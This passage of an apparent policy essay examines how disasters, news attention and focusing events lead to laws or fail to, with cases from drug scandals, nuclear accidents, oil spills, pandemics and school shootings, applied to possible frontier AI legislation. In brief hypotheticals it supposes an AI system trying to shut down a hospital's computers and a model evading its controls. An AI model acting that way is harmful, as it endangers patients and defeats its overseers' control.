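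*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) tested whether news coverage affects relief. Comparing disasters that made the news with those that did not would be misleading, because worse disasters attract both reporters and aid, and officials may alert the press to disasters they already plan to help with. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two things that affected coverage but were unrelated to the victims' needs. These were the Olympic Games and how busy the news was, measured by the minutes evening broadcasts gave to their top three stories.

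The study covered 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The networks reported about one in ten, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance sent relief to about one in five. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 5 to 6 points less likely to receive relief, which cut the usual chance of relief by at least a quarter. A disaster during the Olympics had to cause three times as many casualties to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day.

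The measure of busy news gives a similar result. In one version of the estimates,

change in the chance of relief = 0.0442 × ln(ratio of deaths) − 0.0078 × (extra minutes on the top stories)

A disaster in the busiest news period needs about 5.6 times as many deaths as one in the quietest period to have the same chance of relief. Averaged over the 40 days after a disaster, the top stories took 4.42 minutes in the quietest period and 14.19 in the busiest. That 9.77-minute difference lowers the chance of relief by 0.076, or about 8 percentage points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of deaths raises the chance by 0.0442, so offsetting the drop takes an increase of 0.076 / 0.0442, or 1.72, and e^1.72 is about 5.6.

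Coverage made little difference to whether the largest and smallest disasters received relief. The Indian Ocean earthquake of 2004 was certain to receive it whatever else was happening. For disasters that made the news only when little else was going on, coverage raised the chance of relief by roughly 70 percentage points. That estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 25 points, but clearly above zero.

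This is unusually good evidence that attention itself can change what a government does, but it comes from small decisions. An ambassador could release up to $25,000 at first without asking Congress, whereas a frontier AI law needs months of work and a majority in two chambers. Eisensee and Strömberg also suspect that news influences foreign policy more than domestic policy, where voters have more direct information. It is safer to infer that two equally serious AI accidents could have different effects on legislation if one happened in the same week as a war or an election.

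### How attention fades

News attention to most disasters is brief. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the first report usually aired within days of the disaster, and the chance of coverage fell rapidly for about 20 days. Of the disasters that made the news, 85 percent were covered on only one day.

Public interest in a whole issue fades more slowly. *Up and down with ecology* (Downs, 1972) divides this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. At first, experts are alarmed but the public is not. Dramatic events then alarm the public, who are also confident that government can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise how much money a solution would take and that many of them would lose things they enjoy. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer issue takes over. In the last stage, the issue gets only occasional attention, though usually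 more than before the cycle began.

Downs thought only some issues went through this cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and were not exciting in themselves. Frontier AI fits this description in part. No AI catastrophe has harmed most voters, and many of them use products that a strict law might restrict. But AI is exciting in itself, and new models keep bringing it back into the news.

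Downs based the cycle on his own observation. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested it with 2,071 events in which the US government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. For example, two thirds of the activity in environmental policy came in the 1970s. In five areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, including defence, welfare and education, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it. Reorganisations are an imperfect measure of policy, since an agency can move between departments and keep doing the same work. Still, the result suggests that government activity does not fall back to its earlier level after a peak.

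Peters and Hogwood also noticed that Downs was unclear about whether the public realises the cost before or after government responds. The order matters a great deal because an agency, once created, has staff, a budget and clients who will defend it when the public loses interest. Legislators may never create the agency if the public realises the cost first.

### Crises that last for months

Commentators widely called COVID-19 a focusing event, but DeLeo and colleagues found that it met only part of Birkland's definition. It was rare and harmful. It was not sudden, because the United States had weeks of warning from China, and it was not concentrated, because it spread across the world. Health officials and the American public also did not learn of the outbreak at the same time. Officials knew at least a week earlier, and most Americans were probably not concerned until February or March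 2020.

COVID-19 dominated Congress and the news as much as any focusing event could, but none of the eleven laws Congress passed in response between March and August 2020 aimed to prevent another pandemic. They paid for economic relief, testing and care, or loosened the rules of existing programmes. Researchers writing during the crisis expected broader reform afterwards, and Congress did pass a pandemic preparedness law in December 2022, as part of a spending package.

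To account for such cases, DeLeo and colleagues place focusing events on a continuum with indicators, the statistics that reveal a problem gradually. Earlier work had separated the two, but case counts that rise fast enough can draw attention much as an earthquake does. DeLeo and colleagues also sort disease outbreaks by how quickly cases build up and how long the effects last.

| | Effects last weeks to a couple of months | Effects last many months or years |
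|---|---|---|
| Cases build up slowly | Small Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s, which US policymakers mostly ignored | Avian flu, which left time to prepare and led Congress to revisit vaccine liability law |
| Cases build up quickly | SARS in 2003, which drew intense attention that soon faded | COVID-19, which opened several policy windows, used mostly for relief |

Avian flu is the encouraging case for anyone who wants a law before a catastrophe, because officials responded while the threat was slowly growing. The resulting changes were mostly preparations for a pandemic, though, and did little to make one less likely. The classification is based on a few diseases and describes the circumstances in which officials decide. DeLeo and colleagues stress that whether officials act is still a political choice.

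### Applying the definition to AI

A chemical plant explosion clearly meets Birkland's conditions, but many of the AI events that might prompt a law are harder to classify. The table gives a judgment on a typical example of each type of event, and individual cases will differ.

| Type of event | Sudden | Uncommon | Harmful, or reveals possible harm | Concentrated | Known to officials and public together |
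|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually fails |
| Slow accumulation of harm | Fails | Fails | Yes | Varies | Fails |
| Capability demonstration | Yes | Fails if repeated | Disputed | Usually fails | Only if published at once |
| Insider's public warning | Yes | Fails if repeated | Fails without evidence | Usually fails | Yes |
| Harm whose cause is found months later | Harm yes, cause no | Yes | Yes | Varies | Fails for the cause |

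Suppose an AI system tries to shut down a hospital's computers and an engineer stops it with a minute to spare. This near miss is sudden and uncommon, and it reveals a possible harm to identifiable people. But only the company and the hospital may know about it, and both have reasons to keep quiet. A near miss that becomes public at once can draw as much attention as a disaster. Three Mile Island, for example, produced the busiest network news day of 1979 by Eisensee and Strömberg's measure.

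A slow accumulation of harm, such as thousands of AI-assisted frauds each too small to make the news, lacks the suddenness and rarity of a focusing event. The public also usually learns of it later than banks and police, who see the pattern in their figures first. News coverage is heavily biased against slow harms. Eisensee and Strömberg estimated that a food shortage had to kill 38,920 people for every person killed by a volcano to have the same chance of coverage. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 466 news sources in 123 countries and found that earthquakes, accidents and wildfires received more foreign coverage than floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. Slow harms can still get a response by other routes. In Eisensee and Strömberg's data, the United States sent relief to 30 percent of droughts and 21 percent of earthquakes, although the droughts killed far more people on average.

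In a capability demonstration, researchers show that a model can do something dangerous, such as plan an attack on a power grid, without anyone carrying it out. The potential victims could be almost anyone, so there is no particular town or group to demand a law. Experts may disagree about whether the result would hold outside the laboratory, and if similar demonstrations appear every month, they are no longer uncommon. The developer, and perhaps the government, may also have known about the result for weeks before the public. Demonstrations can still serve as focusing events, as the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik did in 1957. It injured nobody, but Americans could hear the satellite on the radio and understood that a rocket able to launch it might also carry a warhead to their cities.

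An insider's public warning reaches officials and the public at the same time, and the first one from a leading company may come as a shock. It is weaker on the condition of harm, because an engineer who resigns and says that a model is dangerous has offered an opinion, which the company can deny. Documents showing that the model had already evaded its controls would be much stronger, because they would make a hidden near miss public. A warning about a danger to humanity in general also fails the condition that harm be concentrated, and later warnings will seem less remarkable than the first. The warning might still count under Kingdon's looser definition, as a symbol that catches on.

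A harm whose cause emerges months later can meet all five conditions on the day it happens and still draw attention to the wrong problem. If a city loses power in March and investigators find in September that an AI agent was responsible, legislators will have spent the spring discussing the grid. The September finding doesn't meet the conditions of suddenness and shared knowledge, because investigators and the company learn of it first, and most reporters have moved on by then. Something similar happened after the blackout of August 14, 2003, which produced the busiest network news day of that year. Investigators later found that a fault in alarm software had kept control-room operators from seeing the problem develop. In 2005 Congress let regulators make grid reliability standards compulsory but placed no new requirements on the software industry.

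## Disasters that produced laws and disasters that did not

A law followed the 2003 blackout, and many people expect the same after any large disaster. Scholars often say that new regulation follows a crisis, tragedy or scandal, according to Carpenter and Sin's *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). The paper's examples include the Bhopal gas leak and *The Jungle*, Upton Sinclair's novel about meatpacking.

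The outcomes of nine well-known disasters were more mixed. Six factors help explain why they differed: whether officials already knew of the risk, whether a proposal was ready, how clear the cause was, what position industry took, who held power, and how long the response took.

### A poisonous medicine and a stalled bill

In September 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee started shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of a new drug for streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that the company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, although medical journals had already linked the solvent to kidney damage. Many of the people it poisoned were children with sore throats.

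Counts of the dead vary. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* (Cavers) gives at least 73 and perhaps more than 90. *Elixirs, Diluents, and the Passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax) gives 105, and *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Lehnhard, 1973), written for Congress by its research service, gives 107.

Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tracked down more than 234 of the 240 gallons. They could seize the drug only because the company had called it an elixir, which meant an alcoholic solution, and it contained no alcohol. If the label had read "solution", the agency would have had no legal grounds to seize it, because selling an untested poison as medicine was not a crime.

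A bill to replace the weak 1906 drug law had been before Congress since June 1933. Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft it, describes a long series of concessions under pressure from business. Makers of patent medicines fought the FDA's power to seize a product in many places at once. Newspapers and magazines feared losing advertising revenue. Apple growers objected to limits on insecticide residue. Nearly every member of the House had some affected business in their district.

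President Roosevelt signed the act on June 25, 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's official history, credits the public outcry with propelling the bill through Congress. Cavers gives the outcry much less credit. He thought there was seldom reason to doubt that some law would pass, and that the real fight was over its strength. The Senate had passed a version in March 1937, seven months before the first reported death. Cavers also doubted that the public was following the matter. In five years the *New York Times* had put the bill on its front page once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

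The dates and votes Cavers gives suggest that the disaster changed one part of the bill and left the rest as it was, though he says he was not neutral. The drafters of 1933 had kept the FDA in its existing role of catching violations after the event, and Cavers believed that Congress would have accepted nothing more ambitious. After the deaths, the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, proposed barring companies from selling a new drug until the government had found it safe. The Senate passed this without debate, and a fuller House version went into the final act.

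The disaster did much less to advance provisions unrelated to new drugs. In March 1938, five months after the deaths, Congress left drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, the agency patent medicine makers preferred. In June the House sided with apple growers and voted to make it easier for courts to block food and drug regulations, although negotiators from the two chambers later softened the text.

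### A drug disaster that mostly happened elsewhere

Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, whose mothers took it during pregnancy. Its German maker withdrew it in November 1961. The United States escaped most of the harm because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to clear the drug for sale, using a power Congress created in 1938. But American doctors had given it to patients in company trials. Lehnhard reports that an FDA survey in 1962 found 3,879 women of childbearing age who had received it, nine of whom had given birth to a malformed child. Later counts reached 17.

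Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, largely over their prices. In June 1962 a Senate committee removed much of the substance from his bill. On July 15 the *Washington Post* reported Kelsey's refusal, after Kefauver's staff alerted a reporter to it. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments less than three months later, on October 10. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records that the House approved the final text by 347 votes to 0.

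Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited the law to national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three years of work. That is fair about the timing, but much of its content came from Kefauver's bill. The law's best-known rule, that a company must prove a new drug effective as well as safe, had little to do with thalidomide, which worked well enough as a sedative. In 1964 the FDA's commissioner described ten defects in the old law to Congress and tied only one, weak control over experimental drugs, to thalidomide. Others concerned advertising, factory inspection and the naming of drugs.

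Kefauver had set out to lower drug prices, but the newspaper article *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* reported that he had lost his provision to do so. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of the measures to increase price competition were gone by the time the bill passed. Industry's interests probably explain why the safety rules survived and most of the price measures did not. *Time* reported that the leading companies already met high standards and would hardly notice the new safety rules, whereas price competition would have cost them money. Children's deaths and injuries were also a much stronger argument for testing drugs than for making them cheaper.

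Supporters of the first drug law used the elixir deaths to add a requirement that the pending bill lacked. Supporters of the second used thalidomide to revive requirements already in Kefauver's bill, including some that would not have prevented the harm the drug caused.

### An oil spill and a dispute over state law

On March 24, 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Members of Congress had been trying since the 1970s to write a single national law on who pays for oil spills. The House had passed such bills more than once, but they kept failing over preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. Oil and shipping companies wanted a national cap on their liability to replace stricter state laws. Senator George Mitchell of Maine and his allies wanted states to remain free to demand more.

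The deadlock suited the companies fairly well because it left them without a strong federal law. After the spill, the deadlock became much harder to defend. The ship, the owner and the captain were known within hours, and television viewers could understand the pictures of oiled birds and otters without an expert's help. Three more spills in American waters over two days in June 1989 kept the subject in the news, which fits the research DeLeo and colleagues cite on how opportunities for policy change arise as similar events accumulate. In November the House dropped preemption.

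President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act on August 18, 1990, after both chambers had approved the final text without a dissenting vote. The act lets states impose liability beyond the federal limits, phases in double hulls for tankers, and allows up to $1 billion per spill to come from a fund that Congress had created in 1986 but never put into operation. It also bans from Prince William Sound any tanker that had spilled more than a million gallons since March 22, 1989, which in practice meant the Exxon Valdez.

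The law took almost 17 months, far longer than the drug laws took after their disasters, and its supporters gave up less to get it. Mitchell, the strongest opponent of preemption, had become Senate majority leader two months before the spill, which gave him great influence over which bills reached the floor. It is hard to separate the spill's effect on the result from that of his promotion.

### Three nuclear accidents

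The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 changed American nuclear power a great deal without much new legislation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had authority over reactors, so it could write new rules on operator training and emergency planning itself. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, before the end of the year. No American regulator has comparable powers over frontier AI developers, so the same response to an AI accident of similar size would first need a statute.

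Other countries treated Three Mile Island as an American problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the global body for nuclear cooperation, considered what governments should owe each other after an accident, but its members would accept only voluntary guidelines. The guidelines the agency published in 1984 and 1985 covered when to warn neighbouring countries about a radiation release and how to ask for help.

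On April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later, before Moscow had acknowledged the accident. Government experts met in Vienna in July and, in about four weeks, drafted two treaties on the subjects of the guidelines. IAEA members adopted both on September 26, five months after the explosion. One requires a country to notify others of an accident whose radiation could cross its borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide assistance.

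The speed owed a lot to the existing guidelines and to an agency that both Cold War blocs had already joined. It also helped that the treaties did not require any government to change how it built or ran a reactor. A binding agreement on reactor safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, came only in 1994, and it relies mainly on countries reviewing each other's reports. The Soviet leadership also had reason to agree because it badly needed to look cooperative. Mikhail Gorbachev publicly proposed an international warning system less than three weeks after the explosion.

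The Fukushima disaster of March 2011 was rated at the top level of the international scale of nuclear accidents, the same as Chernobyl. In September, IAEA members endorsed an action plan that encouraged safety reviews and expert visits but was not binding. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to require countries to upgrade old reactors as well as make new designs safer. The United States and other governments opposed the amendment, and in 2015 the parties settled for a declaration with no legal force.

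The Fukushima accident led to new laws in Germany and Japan, but not at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The German parliament voted on June 30, 2011, less than four months after the accident, to close the country's reactors by the end of 2022. Germany had a large antinuclear movement and had already enacted a phase-out in 2002, before Angela Merkel's government postponed the closures in 2010. Japan passed a law in June 2012 to create an independent nuclear regulator. National legislatures could act on a majority vote, while the IAEA's members needed broad agreement among countries that ran the reactors.

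### A pandemic agreement after five years

Governments had plenty of warning about pandemics before 2020. They revised the International Health Regulations, the main global rules on reporting outbreaks, after the SARS outbreak of 2003, and Ebola exposed the weaknesses of those rules in 2014. Even so, members of the World Health Organization (WHO) did not agree to negotiate a new pandemic treaty until December 2021, two years after the first cases of COVID-19. They adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025.

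The WHO's pandemic agreement will bind the countries that ratify it once 60 have done so, but it gives the WHO no power to order a lockdown or a vaccine mandate. The hardest part to negotiate was a plan for countries that find a dangerous virus to share samples quickly. In return, participating drug makers would aim to make 20 percent of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments available to the WHO during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Negotiators could not settle how this would work, so they left it to a later annex and agreed that no country could sign the treaty until the annex was finished. The United States, which had announced in January 2025 that it would leave the WHO, took no part in the final talks.

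COVID-19 killed millions of people and disrupted almost every country, so a lack of severity cannot explain the slow result. China and the United States were still arguing about where the virus came from, while no one disputed the source of Chernobyl's fallout. The pandemic also made countries compete for scarce vaccines, whereas after Chernobyl a government could promise to alert its neighbours without giving up anything its own citizens wanted.

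### Two school shootings

On December 14, 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six staff members at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Newtown, Connecticut. Four months later, the US Senate considered a proposal from Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, to require background checks for sales at gun shows and online. Senators voted 54 to 46 in favor, but the proposal needed 60 votes and failed. Only four Republicans voted for it. A ban on assault weapons received 40 votes.

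After the Sandy Hook shooting, Connecticut's legislature took less than four months to pass what the press then called the country's toughest gun law. Democrats had majorities in the legislature, but *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) reports that the two Republicans who represented the area around the school also supported the law, one of them as his party's leader in the state senate. Congress passed no law in response to the shooting.

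On May 24, 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, ten days after a racist attack killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. President Biden signed the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act 32 days after Uvalde. The Senate had approved it by 65 votes to 33, with 15 Republicans in favour.

Public opinion is unlikely to explain the difference. Large majorities of Americans had supported background checks for years, and in a 2022 Gallup poll that Chen and Kappelman cite, 92 percent supported checks on all sales. The new law did not require those checks. It required closer review of buyers under 21, made it harder for people convicted of violence against a dating partner to own guns, and paid for state crisis programmes, mental health care and school safety. Its negotiators had started from what ten Republicans might accept, because they needed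 ten Republican votes to reach 60.

Electoral timing may have helped too. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted for the act, four were retiring and only two were up for reelection that November. The rest had at least two years before their next election. Senators can more easily risk a vote that angers their supporters when those supporters have time to forget it.

### How mass shootings change state gun laws

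*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020), by Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin, looks beyond Sandy Hook and Uvalde to mass shootings across the United States. It compares gun legislation before and after a shooting in the state where it happened with legislation in all other states over the same period. The comparison includes shootings that changed nothing, so it isn't limited to the famous ones that led to laws. Poliquin's summary in The Conversation, *Gun control fails quickly in Congress after each mass shooting*, describes data on more than 20,000 bills and nearly 3,200 enacted laws from 1990 to 2014.

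A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15 percent over the following year, and shootings that got more media coverage led to larger increases. Per death, mass shootings had about 66 times as much effect on the number of bills as other gun homicides, which kill far more people in total. Legislators were evidently reacting to the event and the attention it drew more than to the number of deaths.

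The direction of the new laws depended on which party controlled the legislature. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of enacted laws that loosened gun restrictions roughly doubled in the year after a mass shooting. Where Democrats controlled the legislature, Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin found no significant effect on enacted laws. Democratic legislatures can still respond, as Connecticut's did. The method counts a sweeping ban and a small technical change as one law each, so a single strong law would barely affect the results.

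A disaster does not determine which remedy lawmakers choose. A legislative majority that loosens gun laws after a shooting may sincerely believe that armed bystanders would have saved lives. Similarly, a Congress that blamed a cyberattack on a foreign AI system could decide that American developers needed fewer restrictions to stay ahead.

Chen and Kappelman asked a different question, which was whether individual legislators vote differently after a mass shooting in or near their own district. They scored 14,585 state legislators on gun policy from 2011 to 2022, using votes on bills that a gun control group had classified as stricter, looser or neutral. The score works somewhat like a ranking of tennis players. If p is the probability that legislator i is more supportive of gun restrictions than legislator j, then

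log(p / (1 − p)) = λi − λj

where λi and λj are the two legislators' scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap makes it more certain which of the two is stricter. Chen and Kappelman then followed the scores of 90 legislators affected by 53 shootings and compared them with those of other legislators.

On average, the scores hardly changed. The estimates rule out an effect larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small relative to the differences between legislators. In interviews, California legislators who had experienced a shooting in their district said it had affected them but their party left them little room to act on it. One Republican claimed party leaders had told him that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending his seat. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but found that he posted nothing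 about a gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

The two studies' findings are compatible if a shooting mainly changes which bills a legislature takes up and has little effect on how members vote. A majority that already wanted looser gun laws would then have an occasion to pass them. Neither study can measure much of a shock that moves legislators everywhere at once, because both compare affected places with the rest. If the Uvalde shooting changed minds across the whole country, these comparisons would show little of that change.

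### The nine cases compared

The table reduces each case to a few words, and several of the entries are matters of judgment.

| Event | Risk known beforehand? | Proposal ready? | Cause clear? | Industry's position | Who held power | Result and time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | Yes | Yes, but without safety clearance for new drugs | Within days | Against much of the bill | Democrats, with large majorities | Law in 8 months |
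| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Yes, from Europe | Yes | Yes | Against price measures | Democrats | Law within 3 months of the US news story |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Not for a treaty | Within months | Created its own inspection body | A regulator with existing powers | New US rules, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes | Yes, as voluntary guidelines | Yes, after Soviet delay | Little separate role | IAEA members, including the Soviet Union | Two conventions in 5 months |
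| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Yes | Yes, but deadlocked | Within hours | Against state liability laws | Democratic Congress, Republican president | Law in 17 months |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes | In part | Yes | Countries with reactors resisted new duties | IAEA members | Voluntary plan in 6 months |
| Sandy Hook, 2012 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gun lobby opposed | Democrats, short of 60 senators; Republican House | Defeat in the Senate after 4 months |
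| COVID-19, 2020 | Yes | In part | Origin disputed | Drug makers wary of sharing duties | WHO members | Agreement after 5 years, with an annex missing |
| Uvalde, 2022 | Yes | In pieces, from earlier bills | Yes | Gun lobby opposed | Democrats, with 15 Republican senators | Law in 32 days |

Somebody in authority knew of the danger beforehand in every case, so awareness cannot explain why only some of the disasters produced a law. Having a proposal ready does not fully explain it either, since senators had a finished background-check proposal after Sandy Hook and it did not become law. The amount of harm does not explain the difference, since thalidomide injured very few Americans and led to a major law, while COVID-19 killed more people than the other eight events combined and led to an unfinished agreement.

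Whether opponents can still block a measure matters more. When they could, supporters usually got a law by giving up whatever the opponents minded most. Kefauver lost his price measures, the negotiators after Uvalde left out universal background checks, and the Chernobyl treaties did not cover reactor design. After Sandy Hook, the sponsors narrowed their proposal but still fell six votes short. The Oil Pollution Act is the main exception, because the opponents of the stronger version gave way.

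### Cases chosen because a law followed

People who write about disasters and regulation tend to choose disasters that were followed by a law, because those are the ones recorded in histories of regulation. They can easily find conditions that these disasters share, but studying only these cases makes it hard to know whether the conditions mattered.

To learn whether having a bill ready helps turn a disaster into law, researchers have to study the disasters that produced no law as well as those that did. Suppose that 100 disasters occur, 10 of them lead to a law, and a bill was already waiting in 9 of those 10. A researcher who studied only those 10 would conclude that preparation is close to essential. But if a bill was also waiting in 81 of the 90 disasters that led to no law, then laws followed 9 of the 90 disasters with a bill and 1 of the 10 without. Both rates are 10 percent, so preparation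 made no difference. If a bill was instead waiting in only 11 of the 90 that led to no law, then laws followed 9 of the 20 disasters with a bill and 1 of the 80 without. Those rates are 45 percent and about 1 percent, and preparation would look extremely valuable.

Including Sandy Hook, Fukushima and COVID-19 helps a little, but everyone remembers those failures. The events most likely to be missing are those that killed people but never became famous. The history of the 1938 drug act includes some. Ballentine quotes Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, reminding the public after the elixir deaths that another drug, dinitrophenol, had been killing and blinding people for years, and still was. He also listed poisonings from thyroid and radium preparations and from a rheumatism remedy. Congress had the same bill before it while those people were dying, and the same industries opposed it.

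This comparison is more informative than one between an oil spill and a pandemic, because much else stayed the same. The elixir killed its victims within about two months, and they had all taken one company's product. The other drugs harmed people slowly and in scattered places. The contrast supports Birkland's view that sudden, concentrated harm gets more attention, but it covers only a handful of drugs in one decade.

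Hindsight also biases how a researcher fills in the table. A bill looks more ready in retrospect if it passed than if it failed. Cavers thought the elixir deaths could well have happened even if Congress had passed the 1933 drug bill on the day Copeland introduced it, yet the bill now counts as a solution that was waiting for a disaster. To avoid this bias, a researcher would have to judge each proposal from documents written before the event, ideally without knowing what came next.

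Even a complete historical record would not show what would have happened without these disasters. If Cavers was right that some drug law was coming anyway, the elixir changed the act's contents and perhaps brought it forward by a year or two. Kefauver's bill had much weaker prospects in June 1962, so thalidomide probably made a bigger difference to whether any law passed. Looking only at disasters also leaves out the laws that did not need one. Treaties to protect the ozone layer show that governments can sometimes agree before most people have suffered any harm.

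The nine cases are not independent, because earlier disasters shaped the response to some of the later ones. Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the American market because of a power Congress created in the 1938 act, after Elixir Sulfanilamide, and the 1962 law amended that act. The Chernobyl treaties grew out of guidelines that followed Three Mile Island. Chris Murphy, who led the Democratic side of the talks after Uvalde, had been Newtown's congressman at the time of Sandy Hook and had worked on gun legislation ever since. A disaster that appears to have produced nothing within a year may still have led to a draft, an agency or a senator's commitment that shapes the response to the next one.

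## Laws passed or stalled without a disaster

Legislatures sometimes pass a law against a harm that has not yet happened. In *Anticipatory Policymaking* (2016), the political scientist Rob DeLeo distinguishes the problems behind such laws, which experts expect in the future and which worry people now because they could be catastrophic, from ordinary problems that are already hurting people. His cases are nanotechnology, pandemic influenza and climate change.

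### Counting cases

When a problem has not yet caused a disaster, something else has to draw officials' attention to it. DeLeo, interviewed by Murphy in *Getting Ready for Disaster*, sees the most promise in indicators, such as smoking rates or counts of disease cases. Evaluations of existing programmes can also reveal trouble, but a new danger usually has no programme to evaluate. Someone still has to interpret the indicators and persuade officials, for example, that a few dozen cases of bird flu are the start of a much larger outbreak.

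*Information Matters…Sometimes* (DeLeo, 2017) summarises DeLeo's study of how US policymakers responded to avian flu, swine flu and Ebola. A fast rise in cases gets attention but seldom leads to new laws. The 2014 Ebola epidemic was more than 15 times larger than all earlier outbreaks combined, and officials were too busy managing it to write much legislation. Policymakers often ignore a slow rise, but DeLeo finds that a new law is much more likely when they do notice one, because advocates have time to draft proposals and gather votes.

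His example is avian flu, which led to two laws while it was still causing small outbreaks in Southeast Asia. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 shields vaccine makers from lawsuits, and the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 put the health secretary in charge of the federal response to health emergencies.

Avian flu is a single success, and Hurricane Katrina contributed to it. The hurricane struck four months before the 2005 act and made poor federal preparation a national scandal. DeLeo also cautions that public health is unusual because few people dispute its case counts, whereas conservative and industry groups readily dispute global temperature figures.

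Forecasts and expert reports can also alert officials, but they are easy to ignore. According to First Branch Forecast's *Foresight* (2020), House rules have required committees to study the future since 1975, yet Congress still lags behind the executive branch at this.

### Why such laws tend to be modest

DeLeo told Murphy that governments are reluctant to spend scarce money on a problem that may never arise. They also struggle to show results. Nobody could say how good the avian flu planning was, because the pandemic it was meant for never came. Under those conditions, a law that funds research or planning is easier to defend than one that forbids a profitable activity.

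Modest laws can still prove valuable. The 2006 act created the agency that later helped pay for COVID-19 vaccines, and the 2005 liability shield covered the companies that made them.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, produced a weaker result. A 2003 act of Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for research over four years but gave manufacturers no safety duties. Erik Fisher, a science policy researcher, saw a tension in the act between keeping up with foreign competitors and responding to fears about the technology. The act also asked for attention to social concerns during research itself, which Fisher thought could be a radical change in science policy. In 2006 the city of Berkeley, California, began requiring companies to disclose the nanomaterials they handled. The federal Environmental Protection Agency started a voluntary reporting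 scheme in 2008 and did not make reporting compulsory until 2017. There was no count of people harmed by nanoparticles that could have served the same purpose as the bird flu cases.

Climate adaptation, preparing for a warmer climate rather than slowing the warming, did worse in Congress. The House included adaptation measures in its 2009 climate bill, which the Senate never passed. President Obama then ordered federal agencies to prepare, and President Trump revoked the main order in March 2017.

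*Enacting Forward-Looking Policy in a Democracy* (Fehsenfeld, 2021), an exploratory study of four attempts at long-term legislation in Congress, examines why a 2009 climate bill failed. The bill would have set a declining cap on greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Most voters told pollsters they wanted action on climate change but ranked it near the bottom of their concerns. The sponsors made so many concessions to industry that a major environmental coalition withdrew its support, and Senate leaders never called a vote. A think tank with a much smaller aim, support for federal energy research, succeeded. Congress raised the research budgets by 1.5 percent when the Trump administration wanted to eliminate them.

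Fehsenfeld concludes that Congress takes only small steps without strong public pressure. When the pressure is strong, Congress can pass a sweeping law and correct the flaws later, as it did with the Clean Air Act of 1970. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and two of them followed disasters. The Clean Air Act came after serious air pollution incidents, and the financial reforms of 2010 came after a banking crisis.

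### The ozone treaties

Governments started protecting the ozone layer years before anyone found the ozone hole, though people often remember the hole as the shock that made governments act.

In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. They argued that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. More ultraviolet light would mean more skin cancer. No one had yet measured any loss of ozone.

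Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975. In 1978 federal agencies banned most of them nationwide, using powers Congress had already given them over food, drugs and chemicals. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans. The bans caused manufacturers little trouble because they could switch to other propellants or to pumps, which were often cheaper. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, foam and industrial cleaning, and governments mostly left those uses alone.

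In March 1985, governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone research but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by roughly a third in about a decade. In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC production in industrialised countries before the end of the century.

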